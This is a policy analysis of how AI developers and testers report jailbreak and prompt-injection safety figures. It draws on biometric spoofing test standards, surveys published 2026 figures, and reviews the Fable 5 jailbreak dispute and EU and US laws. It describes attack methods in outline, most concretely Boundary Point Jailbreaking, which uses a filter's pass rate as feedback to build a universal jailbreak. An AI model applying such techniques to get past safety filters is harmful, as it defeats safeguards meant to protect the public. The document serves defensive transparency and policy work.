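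A Common Criteria certificate applies to a fixed version of a product, but an AI model's name does not identify a fixed version, because the developer can replace a filter after release and keep the name. The five factors used to calculate attack potential would still be good headings for describing an AI attacker's effort. The points assigned to each factor would not transfer, since laboratories can score smartcard attacks consistently only because they have agreed on methods for carrying them out.

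The FDA can ask for unpublished test reports because the manufacturer needs its permission to sell. A rule that applies only to published AI figures is weaker, because a developer can avoid it by publishing nothing. AI rules could still adopt the division between a summary for users and a fuller file for the regulator, since it doesn't depend on approval before sale.

None of the three regimes normally produces the kind of number that AI developers publish. Cryptographers calculate limits, Common Criteria laboratories pass or fail a product, and device makers describe their security in words. Diagnostic tests have error rates, but these aren't measured against an opponent who adapts. Tests of biometric systems are a closer match because they measure an error rate against people who are trying to cheat.

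### Fake fingers and faces

A phone or banking app that recognises faces or fingerprints also has to detect photographs, masks and gelatine fingers used to fool it. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 30107-3, is the international standard for testing this detection and reporting the results.

Its basic error rate covers one type of fake at a time:

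error rate for a type = fakes of that type accepted as real / fakes of that type presented

Fakes belong to the same type if they are made by the same recipe, no matter whose face or fingerprint they copy. If a tester wants one number for a given attack potential, the standard uses the rate for the most successful type at that potential, not the average across types.

ISO/IEC gives a statistical reason for keeping the types of fakes separate. Testers who measure how often a system confuses two honest people can recruit a representative sample of users, but nobody can draw a representative sample of fakes. For fingerprints alone, differences in material, thickness, moisture and temperature produce tens of thousands of possible types. An average over the fakes in one test describes only those fakes, just as an average over jailbreaks describes only the jailbreaks tested.

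The standard includes an example with two systems and ten types of fake. If testers show each type 100 times, the results are:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Types 1 to 9: fakes accepted | 0 of 900 | 135 of 900 |
| Type 10: fakes accepted | 100 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Average over all fakes | 10% | 15% |
| Most successful type | 100% | 15% |

System 1 looks better on average, but anyone who brings the tenth fake gets in every time. Even an attacker who doesn't know which fake works does better against System 1. Trying each type once always succeeds there, whereas against System 2 it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, if the attempts are independent. The attacker also learns which fake to use against System 1 next time. System 1 would be the better choice only if its operator could keep the tenth fake out.

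A public comment in NIST (2020) quotes an earlier US guideline that recommended at least 90% resistance to each relevant type of attack. System 1 averages 90% but would not have met the recommendation, because its resistance to at least one type is below 90%.

An overall limit is useful even when each type of attack has its own limit, because the two catch different weaknesses. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies systems that compare a selfie with an identity document. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) has a laboratory try 14 types of fake 150 times each, for 2,100 attempts in all. The system may accept up to 10 fakes of any one type (7%, rounded) and up to 84 overall (4%). A system that accepted 84 fakes, all of one type, would meet the overall limit even though that type succeeded 56% of the time. If it instead accepted 10 fakes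 of every type, it would meet the limit for each type but exceed the overall limit, with 140 errors.

### Levels defined by time, skill and cost

The best-known levels of difficulty for biometric spoofing tests come from iBeta, an American test laboratory, not from ISO/IEC 30107-3, which sets none. VU Security, whose product iBeta has tested, says on its page *ISO/IEC 30107-3* that attributing these levels to the standard is the industry's most repeated mistake. iBeta's brochure *PAD Testing* (2022) makes the same mistake. FIDO has its own scale.

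| Level | Time | Skill and resources | Typical fakes of a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| iBeta 1 | 8 hours per type | Simple methods, $30 of materials per type | Photographs, paper masks, short videos |
| iBeta 2 | 24 hours per type | Mid-level methods, $300 of materials per type | Silicone, latex or resin masks, 3D animation |
| iBeta 3 | Looser limit | Looser budget, custom-made tools | Hyper-realistic masks |
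| FIDO A | Up to a day | Layman, standard equipment | Photographs, cheap deepfakes from one photograph |
| FIDO B | Up to a week | Proficient, some specialised equipment | Paper masks, videos of the person |
| FIDO C | More than a week | Experts, specialised or bespoke equipment | Silicone masks, 3D-printed faces |

The dollar limits date from 2022, though Biometric Update's *RealSense, Unikrew, Pixel confirmed to iBeta biometric PAD Level 2* gives the same $300 limit for tests in March 2026.

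iBeta and FIDO rank attacks differently. A silicone mask belongs to iBeta's middle level but to FIDO's top level, C, which FIDO's certification tests don't cover. iBeta's time limits, set in hours, apply only to the testing, while FIDO's figures, given in days, include the time needed to make the fake. FIDO also certifies fingerprint and face sensors at "BioLevel" 1 or 2. The laboratory uses the same types of attack at both levels but allows an error rate of up to 15% at the first and 7% at the second. "Level 2" can therefore mean a stronger attacker or a stricter pass mark, depending on whether iBeta or FIDO awarded it.

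Higher levels can also use fewer types of fake, so they aren't simply harder versions of the lower ones. iBeta's Level 1 test uses six types and Level 2 uses five. In a Level 3 test described in Biometric Update's *Incode aces iBeta Level 3 biometric PAD test*, the laboratory tried three types on each of two devices.

The FIDO Alliance also expects to revise its ratings as knowledge of each attack spreads, and it already places some deepfake videos at the lowest level because anyone can make them with cheap tools. A successful jailbreak can become easy to repeat much faster, since a working prompt is so easy to copy, so each rating on an AI scale would need a date.

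### What a public letter tells a buyer

When a product passes, iBeta writes a confirmation letter that the client may publish. *Verigram PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (Borgstrom, 2026) reports a test of software that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. The one-page letter lists the software version, the phone and its operating system, the browser and the test dates. The testers spent up to eight hours on each type of fake, using simple, readily available methods, and the people whose faces they copied supplied good photographs and videos. None of the 900 attacks succeeded.

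A buyer learns little from the 0% beyond the fact that the product passed, because iBeta's brochure allows no successful attacks at Level 1. The description of the attacker is more informative. The statistical evidence is also weaker than 900 attempts suggest, because the laboratory made only 150 attempts with each type of fake. Zero successes in 150 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2% at the 95% confidence level. For the Level 2 test in iBeta's *Nubarium PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026), with 60 attempts per type, the same calculation gives about 5%. Neither result covers types of fake that the laboratory didn't try.

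The Verigram letter omits what the testers knew about the detection method, although ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires evaluation reports to include it. It also omits the rate at which the software rejects real people, leaving that to the full report. That rate matters because a system that rejected everyone would accept 0% of fakes, just as a model that refused every request would have a perfect jailbreak score.

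Readers can't tell how many products failed. iBeta notes that some clients choose not to publish their letters. According to a sponsored Biometric Update article, *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, companies may retry twice after failing the preliminary review and once after failing the test itself. The Verigram letter doesn't mention whether there were earlier attempts. The published results can therefore all be zeros even if, as Schuckers (2025) judges in slides on the subject, detecting fakes is "still not a solved problem". The US Federal Trade Commission has also pursued one company, IntelliVision, over its anti-spoofing claims.

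iBeta limits each result to the version it tested. Borgstrom (2025), in *Iris ID PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter*, covers version 2.4.2 of a face-checking algorithm, while iBeta's *Iris ID PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2026) covers version 2.5.3, which the laboratory tested about five months later. Taken strictly, neither version has both results in these letters. The rule is sensible, since ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes in hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless. But somebody still has to order the new test. iBeta's *VU Security Levels 1 and 2 Retest Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes a retest that took place because the company asked for it, with fewer fakes and less time than a full test.

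Attackers can also bypass the camera and feed a false video directly into the software. ISO/IEC 30107-3 excludes these injection attacks. Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* reports that Allgrove, of the test laboratory Ingenium, considers detection of physical fakes fairly mature and injection the industry's main fear in 2026. ISO has started a separate standard for injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. A European standard for identity checks already requires injection tests, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. A 0% result for masks, though still correct, doesn't show whether a system can stop an injected video.

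### Which features fit AI figures

AI developers could easily report the success rate for the most successful type of attack beside the average. In Franco's tests of Fable 5, the pooled rate of 2.72% was about half the rate for tree search alone, so it understates the success that an attacker who picks the better method can expect. The highest rate is also harder to lower by adding weak attacks. If testers added 90 types of fake that never work to the ISO/IEC example, System 1's average would fall from 10% to 1%, but the rate for the most successful type would stay at 100%. An AI developer could lower an average in the same way by adding old jailbreaks that the model already refuses.

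However, chance can push up the highest measured rate. Suppose 14 types of attack each have a true success rate of 4%, and a tester makes 150 independent attempts with each. The highest of the 14 measured rates will be 6% or more about nine times in ten. Testers can remedy this by publishing the counts for every type and repeating the most successful attack on fresh cases. They also have to define the types narrowly. The FIDO Alliance counts photographs from two printer models as different types, but a label such as "role-play" could cover both a famous old prompt and a new one that works much better.

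FIDO requires the laboratory's report to the vendor to include details that suit AI as well. They include what the evaluator knew about the defence, how experienced each tester was, how much effort the fakes took to make, whether the laboratory customised them for the system, and whether the recipes changed during the test. These details cover the attacker's knowledge, preparation and adaptation without giving away a working attack. The laboratory may share the report only with the vendor and FIDO, so a public AI version would need to be shorter. ISO/IEC lets summaries for general readers omit or generalise sensitive details such as recipes.

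Exact versions, settings and test dates matter even more for AI than for a face scanner, because an AI developer can change the safeguards at any time. Each figure should include its test date. It should expire, or at least carry a warning, when the developer changes a safeguard that affects it. It also needs a second figure beside it, measured with the same settings, for how often the system wrongly refuses legitimate requests.

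Reports should state in ordinary words, next to the figure, what the test left out. In a report on the website of the face recognition company FaceTec, the laboratory BixeLab states that the testers tried only conventional and well-known attacks. An AI developer could use almost the same sentence to describe a static test.

Numbered levels are less suitable for now because AI testers have no agreed way to measure the resources an attack takes or rate its difficulty. Even in biometrics, where testers have decades of experience with physical fakes, ISO/IEC warns that different laboratories may not reproduce each other's error rates. Stating the attacker would explain many differences between AI figures, but it would not make the figures directly comparable.

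FIDO requires laboratories to give the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials for the fakes well before the test. Copying this rule would harm AI testing, because a developer with that much notice could train the model to refuse those particular attacks, which would turn even an adaptive test into a static one. If a developer did see the attacks in advance, readers need to know that too.

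## What AI developers and testers disclose today

iBeta's confirmation letters follow one form, so a buyer knows where to look for the details of a test. AI developers and testers have no such form. The eight safety figures in the table below date from 2026 and come from announcements, system cards, websites, a benchmark paper and news reports.

The first four are OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for their own safeguards. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, quotes the one about a new filter. The other four come from outside testers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a website with test results for dozens of models. *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes FAR.AI's attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, covers Cisco's attempts to get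 information about biological weapons from major chatbots. The last is the MLCommons benchmark.

"Not stated" applies only to the place named in the first column. Another document may give the detail.

| Place and figure | Adaptation to the defence | Turns and attempts | Access | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement: GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Anything but a refusal |
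| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card: 9.26% of injections succeed in coding tasks | Attacker trained against earlier models | 200 attempts per scenario | Plants text that the agent reads | A successful injection, counted per attempt and per scenario |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 card: no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours | People who saw when a filter blocked them | About 100,000 attempts | Own system prompts and a coding tool, but no API | A universal jailbreak |
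| Poireault's quotation: a new classifier stops one technique "in over 99% of cases" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Anything the classifier lets through |
| Gray Swan's front page: chemical misuse attacks break GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time | Attacks come from public contests | One attempt | Not stated | A "break", not defined |
| Maple and colleagues' paper: eight models answer 18.65% of jailbreak prompts unsafely | Known techniques only | One turn | The prompt, but not the system prompt or weights | A breach of a written standard |
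| *Security Stress Test*, summary: 98–100% success against DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Low-skill attackers | Not stated | API | Getting past the safeguards, not defined |
| Constantin's headline and summary: up to 88% success against major chatbots | Not stated | Up to five turns | Not stated | Information about biological weapons |

The system cards and the MLCommons paper describe the attacker most fully. The announcement and the news reports leave out most of this detail, partly because they are short. Outside testers aren't consistently more open than developers. For example, Gray Swan's front page has less detail about the attacker than Anthropic's system cards.

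The missing number of attempts hardly matters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because FAR.AI's low-skill attackers got past its safeguards almost every time in every area tested. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor also worked unchanged.

### Two kinds of attempt in Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks and keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. Its chemical and biological misuse tests cover 54 models. For each model, it publishes the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt.

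| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are easier to compare than figures from different developers' system cards, because one tester ran the same benchmark on all three models. But they describe an attacker who stops after one attempt. If an average of 1.4% of attempts succeed, the success rate after 100 independent attempts could be anywhere up to 76%.

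The benchmark includes both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so one attempt can apparently be a whole conversation. In Gray Swan's public contests, an attempt is a single message. If someone breaks a model with the tenth message of a conversation, that is one success in one attempt when attempts are counted as conversations, but one in ten when they are counted as messages.

In the contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. Only 2.8% of the messages broke a model, but 26% of the participants succeeded at least once, and participants broke all 24 models in the published ranking. Failure rates ranged from 0.3% of messages for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

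### One prompt and known techniques

The MLCommons benchmark comes closest to the proposed disclosure. Maple and colleagues describe the attacker and list what they did not test, including longer conversations, AI agents and changes to the weights. They sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, both unaltered and rewritten with jailbreak techniques. The results cover 11 techniques.

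Their main measure is the Resilience Gap, the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share under attack:

88.92% − 81.35% = 7.57 percentage points

This average hides a large difference between models. The three smaller ones, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. For the average over all eight to be 7.57, the five larger ones must have averaged about zero:

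(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5 points

Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not attacked. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including genuine robustness, a failure to understand the rewritten prompts and errors by the judges. A model may also refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, even if the request inside it is harmless. That would protect it from people who copy old prompts, but might not from someone who writes a new one.

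MLCommons describes the attacker even though it withholds the prompts, templates and code, and shares the evidence only with authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

### What drops out of the summary

A developer may describe the attacker in the technical part of a document but not in the summary. In the summary of its GPT-6 Astra card, for example, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. OpenAI repeats this in a separate safety overview. It bases the claim on offline tests and on a programme of jailbreak testing "and remediation", meaning it fixed problems the testers found. Readers need to know whether the testers tried new attacks after the fixes or only repeated the old ones.

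OpenAI is also more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk. Jailbreak test results may therefore depend on the type of account, so the description of the attacker's access should include it.

Similarly, Anthropic reports in the summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, but that sentence gives neither the rate nor the number of attempts. Anthropic gives both for the card's browser tests.

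Lack of space doesn't explain the omission. The summary in Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 takes three sentences to distinguish single-turn from multi-turn requests and note that the system prompt on claude.ai improved the results.

Some safety claims are purely qualitative. The introduction to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as "strong". A rule that covers only numbers and countable statements would not apply to "strong" or "significantly more robust", so a developer could avoid it by replacing figures with adjectives.

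### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Its evidence for the safeguards included a bug bounty in which about 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak. The model was offline before the end of the month because of a jailbreak.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that within days of Fable 5's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The Commerce Department then issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from the model, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by cutting off public access entirely. The government had never before used these powers to restrict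 an AI model.

Anthropic and the administration described the same jailbreak differently. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and complained that it had received only "verbal evidence". The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

Fable 5 was still unavailable on 26 June, but it and Mythos 5 were both back by 1 July. Anthropic (2026) called the outcome a "constructive resolution". Anthropic also confirmed that Fable 5 was available to all users worldwide, which the directive would not have allowed.

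The "over 99%" figure for the new classifier dates from this return and concerns the technique that prompted the directive. It is useful evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported vulnerability, but it could have come from a static test that replayed the original attack unchanged.

Others besides Amazon's researchers have attacked Fable 5's safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker's earlier claim of a jailbreak, which Anthropic rejected. Schneier on Security's blog post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the failure of the safeguards as settled.

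| Attacker | Result | Stated about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty participants | No universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours | They had no API access, and attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | A jailbreak for single requests within hours, extended to longer agent tasks within days | A government team with access to the safeguards |
| A hacker | A claimed jailbreak, which Anthropic disputes | The attack used prompts |
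| Researchers at Amazon and other companies | A jailbreak whose severity the two sides disputed | The officials' source was a "trusted partner" |

The first two results come from the same system card and are compatible. The institute may have been better at the task than the bounty participants, and its jailbreak did not have to be universal. Amazon's report would have surprised a reader who saw only the first result more than a reader who saw both.

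Testing hours also become weaker evidence of safety as attack methods improve. CNAS cites a January 2026 result in which Anthropic's defences withstood 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In February the UK institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a way to get feedback from a filter that refuses every harmful prompt. The attacker adds random distortions to a batch of these prompts until some get through. The share that gets through is the feedback, and the attacker changes the attack text to raise it. The attacker then gradually removes the distortions while keeping that share high, until the attack works on undistorted prompts.

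In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The January and April results are for different companies' safeguards, so they don't measure how much the new method helped. Still, a claim that states testing hours should also state the date and methods.

### Rating a jailbreak after someone finds it

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with partners in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. The aim is to let companies and governments describe a jailbreak's risk in the same terms. The scale has four axes:

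| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Results that match an expert's work or greatly speed it up | Results that existing tools already provide |
| Breadth | The technique works on many tasks or targets | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work | The attacker needs time and skill with language models |
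| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance when nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it. SecurityBrief UK reports that one of Anthropic's examples of a critical jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

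The last two axes resemble the two parts of ENISA's smartcard scores, since discoverability covers finding the attack and ease of weaponisation covers carrying it out. A high smartcard score means a difficult attack, however, whereas a high CJS score means an easy one. ENISA also assumes that whoever finds an attack will share it, while Anthropic's scale gives a lower discoverability score to an attack that is kept secret. A jailbreak that anyone could find in an afternoon but a trusted reporter keeps secret fits the descriptions of both the highest and the lowest discoverability score. This is a serious weakness in a case like Amazon's, because the next person to find the jailbreak may not be trustworthy.

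CNAS had already proposed four axes. Three largely match Anthropic's, but the fourth, "depth", records whether a jailbreak works for one turn, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic's axes do not record the number of turns. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale modelled on CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws.

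All three proposals rate jailbreaks that somebody has already found, so they can't replace an attacker model in a safety claim. Gray Swan's 1.4% has no CJS level. A model with no known jailbreak has no rating either, whether its safeguards are strong or nobody has tried to break them. A developer could use the scale to make a safety claim, such as "nobody has found a CJS-4 jailbreak", but readers would need to know who had looked for one.

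### What the attacker model would have settled

If the company had stated the attacker it assumed, readers would have seen that Amazon's report did not contradict Anthropic's claim. The claim was about universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic described Amazon's as narrow. The bounty was also weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist professional researchers, because its participants had attacked a different model and had no API access.

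The same three items would have made Amazon's report more useful. The statements that CNAS quotes don't include what access the researchers had, how many attempts they made or whether they had tuned the attack to Fable 5's filters. If the report had said, for example, that two researchers with ordinary API accounts succeeded after 60 conversations, without inside knowledge of the filters, officials could have inferred that many other people might do the same. They couldn't infer that from the partner's credibility.

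However, stating the attacker would not have proved that the jailbreak worked. Anthropic objected that the evidence was verbal, and a verbal description of the attacker would not have met that objection. CNAS recommends that two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. Officials would also still have had to judge whether a narrow jailbreak justified taking a widely used product offline.

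### The success criterion as a fourth item

The parties also needed to agree on what counted as a dangerous success. In cybersecurity this is difficult, because defenders and criminals ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

- prohibited use, such as writing ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits;
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning public servers;
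- benign use, such as debugging.

The classifiers aim to block the first two categories. They also block many requests in the third and some in the fourth, as a safety margin. An attacker can therefore bypass a classifier and obtain something Anthropic would have preferred to allow. A tester who counts every bypass as a success would count this one, but Anthropic might not.

Finding vulnerabilities is the hardest case. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to withhold only vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, so whether an answer is dangerous depends partly on what competitors' models can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same answer today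 would be CJS-0.

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts. Twenty get past the classifier, six of those produce prohibited or high-risk material, and one of the six gives the attacker something that no widely available tool could. The same attacker therefore has a success rate of 20%, 6% or 1%, depending on which outcome counts as success.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) used a more practical criterion in covert tests in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that the agency obtained "verified, feasible attacks" from all four services in under 12 hours each. Two produced instructions for a bomb, and two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid. A vague answer that only broke a company's policy would not have counted.

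A disclosure rule should therefore require the success criterion as a fourth item. For tests of misuse, it should state what output counts as a success, who judges it and, if the criterion compares the output with what existing tools can do, the date of that comparison. An entry could read: "A success is working exploit code for a flaw that no other widely available model could exploit on 1 June 2026, as judged by two security specialists." The government might consider this definition too narrow, but officials and the developer would at least know which part they disagreed about.

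## Which existing laws could carry the requirement

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to state the assumed attacker next to a published safety figure. Several come close, and in some cases a regulator or standards body could add the requirement without new legislation.

| Instrument | Does it reach published safety figures? | Does it ask about adaptation, attempts or access? | What it would take to add them |
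|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Only figures in the instructions for use | Not by name, but it asks what could affect robustness | A technical standard |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Only figures in a public summary | Partly, in a report to the regulator | A revised Code for companies that sign it, new law for the rest |
| California's SB 53 | Only claims about catastrophic risk | No | New law |
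| New York's RAISE Act | Only claims about catastrophic risk | No | A state regulation |
| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act | Any claim likely to mislead customers | No, but leaving them out can be deceptive | Individual cases, guidance or a federal rule |
| White House testing framework | Unknown | Unknown | The companies' agreement |
| NIST and ISO/IEC standards | Only if a developer adopts them | Depends on the final texts | Finished standards |

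### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act has rules for high-risk systems, which include AI for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants (Annex III) and AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices (Annex I). The supplier of a high-risk system must give instructions for use to the deployer, the organisation that will use the system.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the supplier tested and that the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. An attacker who gets 200 attempts instead of one is arguably such a circumstance. A bank whose instructions gave a 2% attack success rate could argue that the supplier should also have stated the number of attempts. The supplier might reply that "circumstances" means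 ordinary conditions of use, such as poor lighting for a camera, and the article doesn't settle the point.

The European Commission's *Article 15* is narrower, because it requires suppliers to declare only accuracy levels and metrics. A supplier might therefore give a figure for accuracy but only a sentence about robustness. Article 15 also requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities. This wording covers someone who plants a prompt injection, but a jailbreaker is often a customer or employee who is authorised to use the system. A standard that followed the wording closely could leave out jailbreaks.

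The easiest way to add the attacker model is through a harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, a supplier who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A standard on robustness could require the instructions to state whether the attacker adapts to the defence, how many attempts they get and what access they have. CEN and CENELEC were behind schedule in October 2025, when they announced measures to deliver the main AI standards by the end of 2026. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) compares the law's wording with machine learning research to help the people writing the standards.

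White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

Even then, neither article would apply to the 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Being powerful doesn't by itself make a general-purpose model a high-risk system, and the rate appears in a launch post rather than in a set of instructions.

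### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models separate duties, including adversarial testing. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter.

The Code already contains an attacker model with numbers in it, though for stealing a model's weights, not for jailbreaking. Each company must set a security goal that names the attackers its security should stop. These include outsiders who don't work for a state, whom the Code defines as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. They spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. If "several months" means three, and everyone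 works a 40-hour week, the effort is:

10 people × 13 weeks × 40 hours = 5,200 hours

That is about five times the 1,000 hours of work in Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5. The definition also covers four of the five factors that Common Criteria laboratories score, and it shows that a regulator's code can describe an attacker in two or three lines.

The Code is vaguer about misuse. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and companies must test them with state-of-the-art techniques. When testers try to bring out everything a model can do, they must be at least as capable as the people likely to misuse it in the relevant risk scenario. This in effect sets a minimum strength for the assumed attacker, but the company writes the scenario, so it has a lot of influence over that minimum.

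Companies describe their tests in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Code comes close to asking for the attacker model there:

| Item | What the report must include | What the Code doesn't ask for by name |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | How the company ran its tests and drew out the model's abilities | Whether the attacker knew the safeguards and revised the attack |
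| Turns and attempts | The tests and tasks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each | The number of turns, and of attempts per goal |
| Access | The access and resources that internal and outside testers had | How the testers' access compares with the public's |
| Success criterion | How the company scored the tests | Who or what judged each reply |

A strict regulator could read "how the evaluations were conducted" as covering every entry in the last column.

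The public gets much less, because companies have to publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. The FDA's guidance on medical devices divides the information in much the same way.

Even the regulator may struggle to compare the reports. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they evaluate biological risks. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a public taxonomy of the decisions behind such claims, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Developers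 would still be free to make these decisions as they chose, but they would have to disclose them.

The AI Office can already ask what attacker a developer assumed when it calculated a published percentage, if the Office needs the answer to check compliance. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, with extra ones on Article 55 for developers of the riskiest models. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Confidentiality rules would generally keep a developer's answer about the attacker from the public.

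Creating a public duty for signatories would take about one more sentence in the Code: "Any safety figure in the summary must come with the attacker model." Companies that haven't signed are harder to reach. The Commission can amend the Act's lists of required documents without new legislation, but those documents go to regulators and to businesses that build on the model. To make every developer tell the public which attacker model it assumed, the EU would probably have to amend the Act itself. EU consumer law already prohibits misleading omissions in marketing to consumers, and authorities can require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims.

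### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main provisions are in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and can do so in a system card. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The section doesn't mention attackers, attempts or access. It encourages but doesn't require developers to follow industry best practice in these reports.

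SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The ban doesn't depend on where a statement appears, so it covers launch posts as well as system cards. But the subject matter is narrow. The definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) starts with a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's version then requires a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

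- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's list is the same. A misleading claim about biological weapon jailbreaks would probably fall under the ban. OpenAI's 91.5% figure is a harder case because it concerns people who ask a model for help with hacking. If such a person closely supervises the attack, the model isn't acting without human oversight. Most prompt injection figures for office work would also fall outside the ban.

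California also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer tests its biology safeguards against a list of old prompts, trying each one once, and announces that the safeguards stop 99% of attacks. If its own staff had broken them in an afternoon, it could hardly plead good faith. If nobody had tried stronger attacks, its defence would be better, though a court might still find the claim unreasonable. The exemption therefore gives developers a small reason not to look for stronger attacks. A California State Assembly analysis lists the exemption among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

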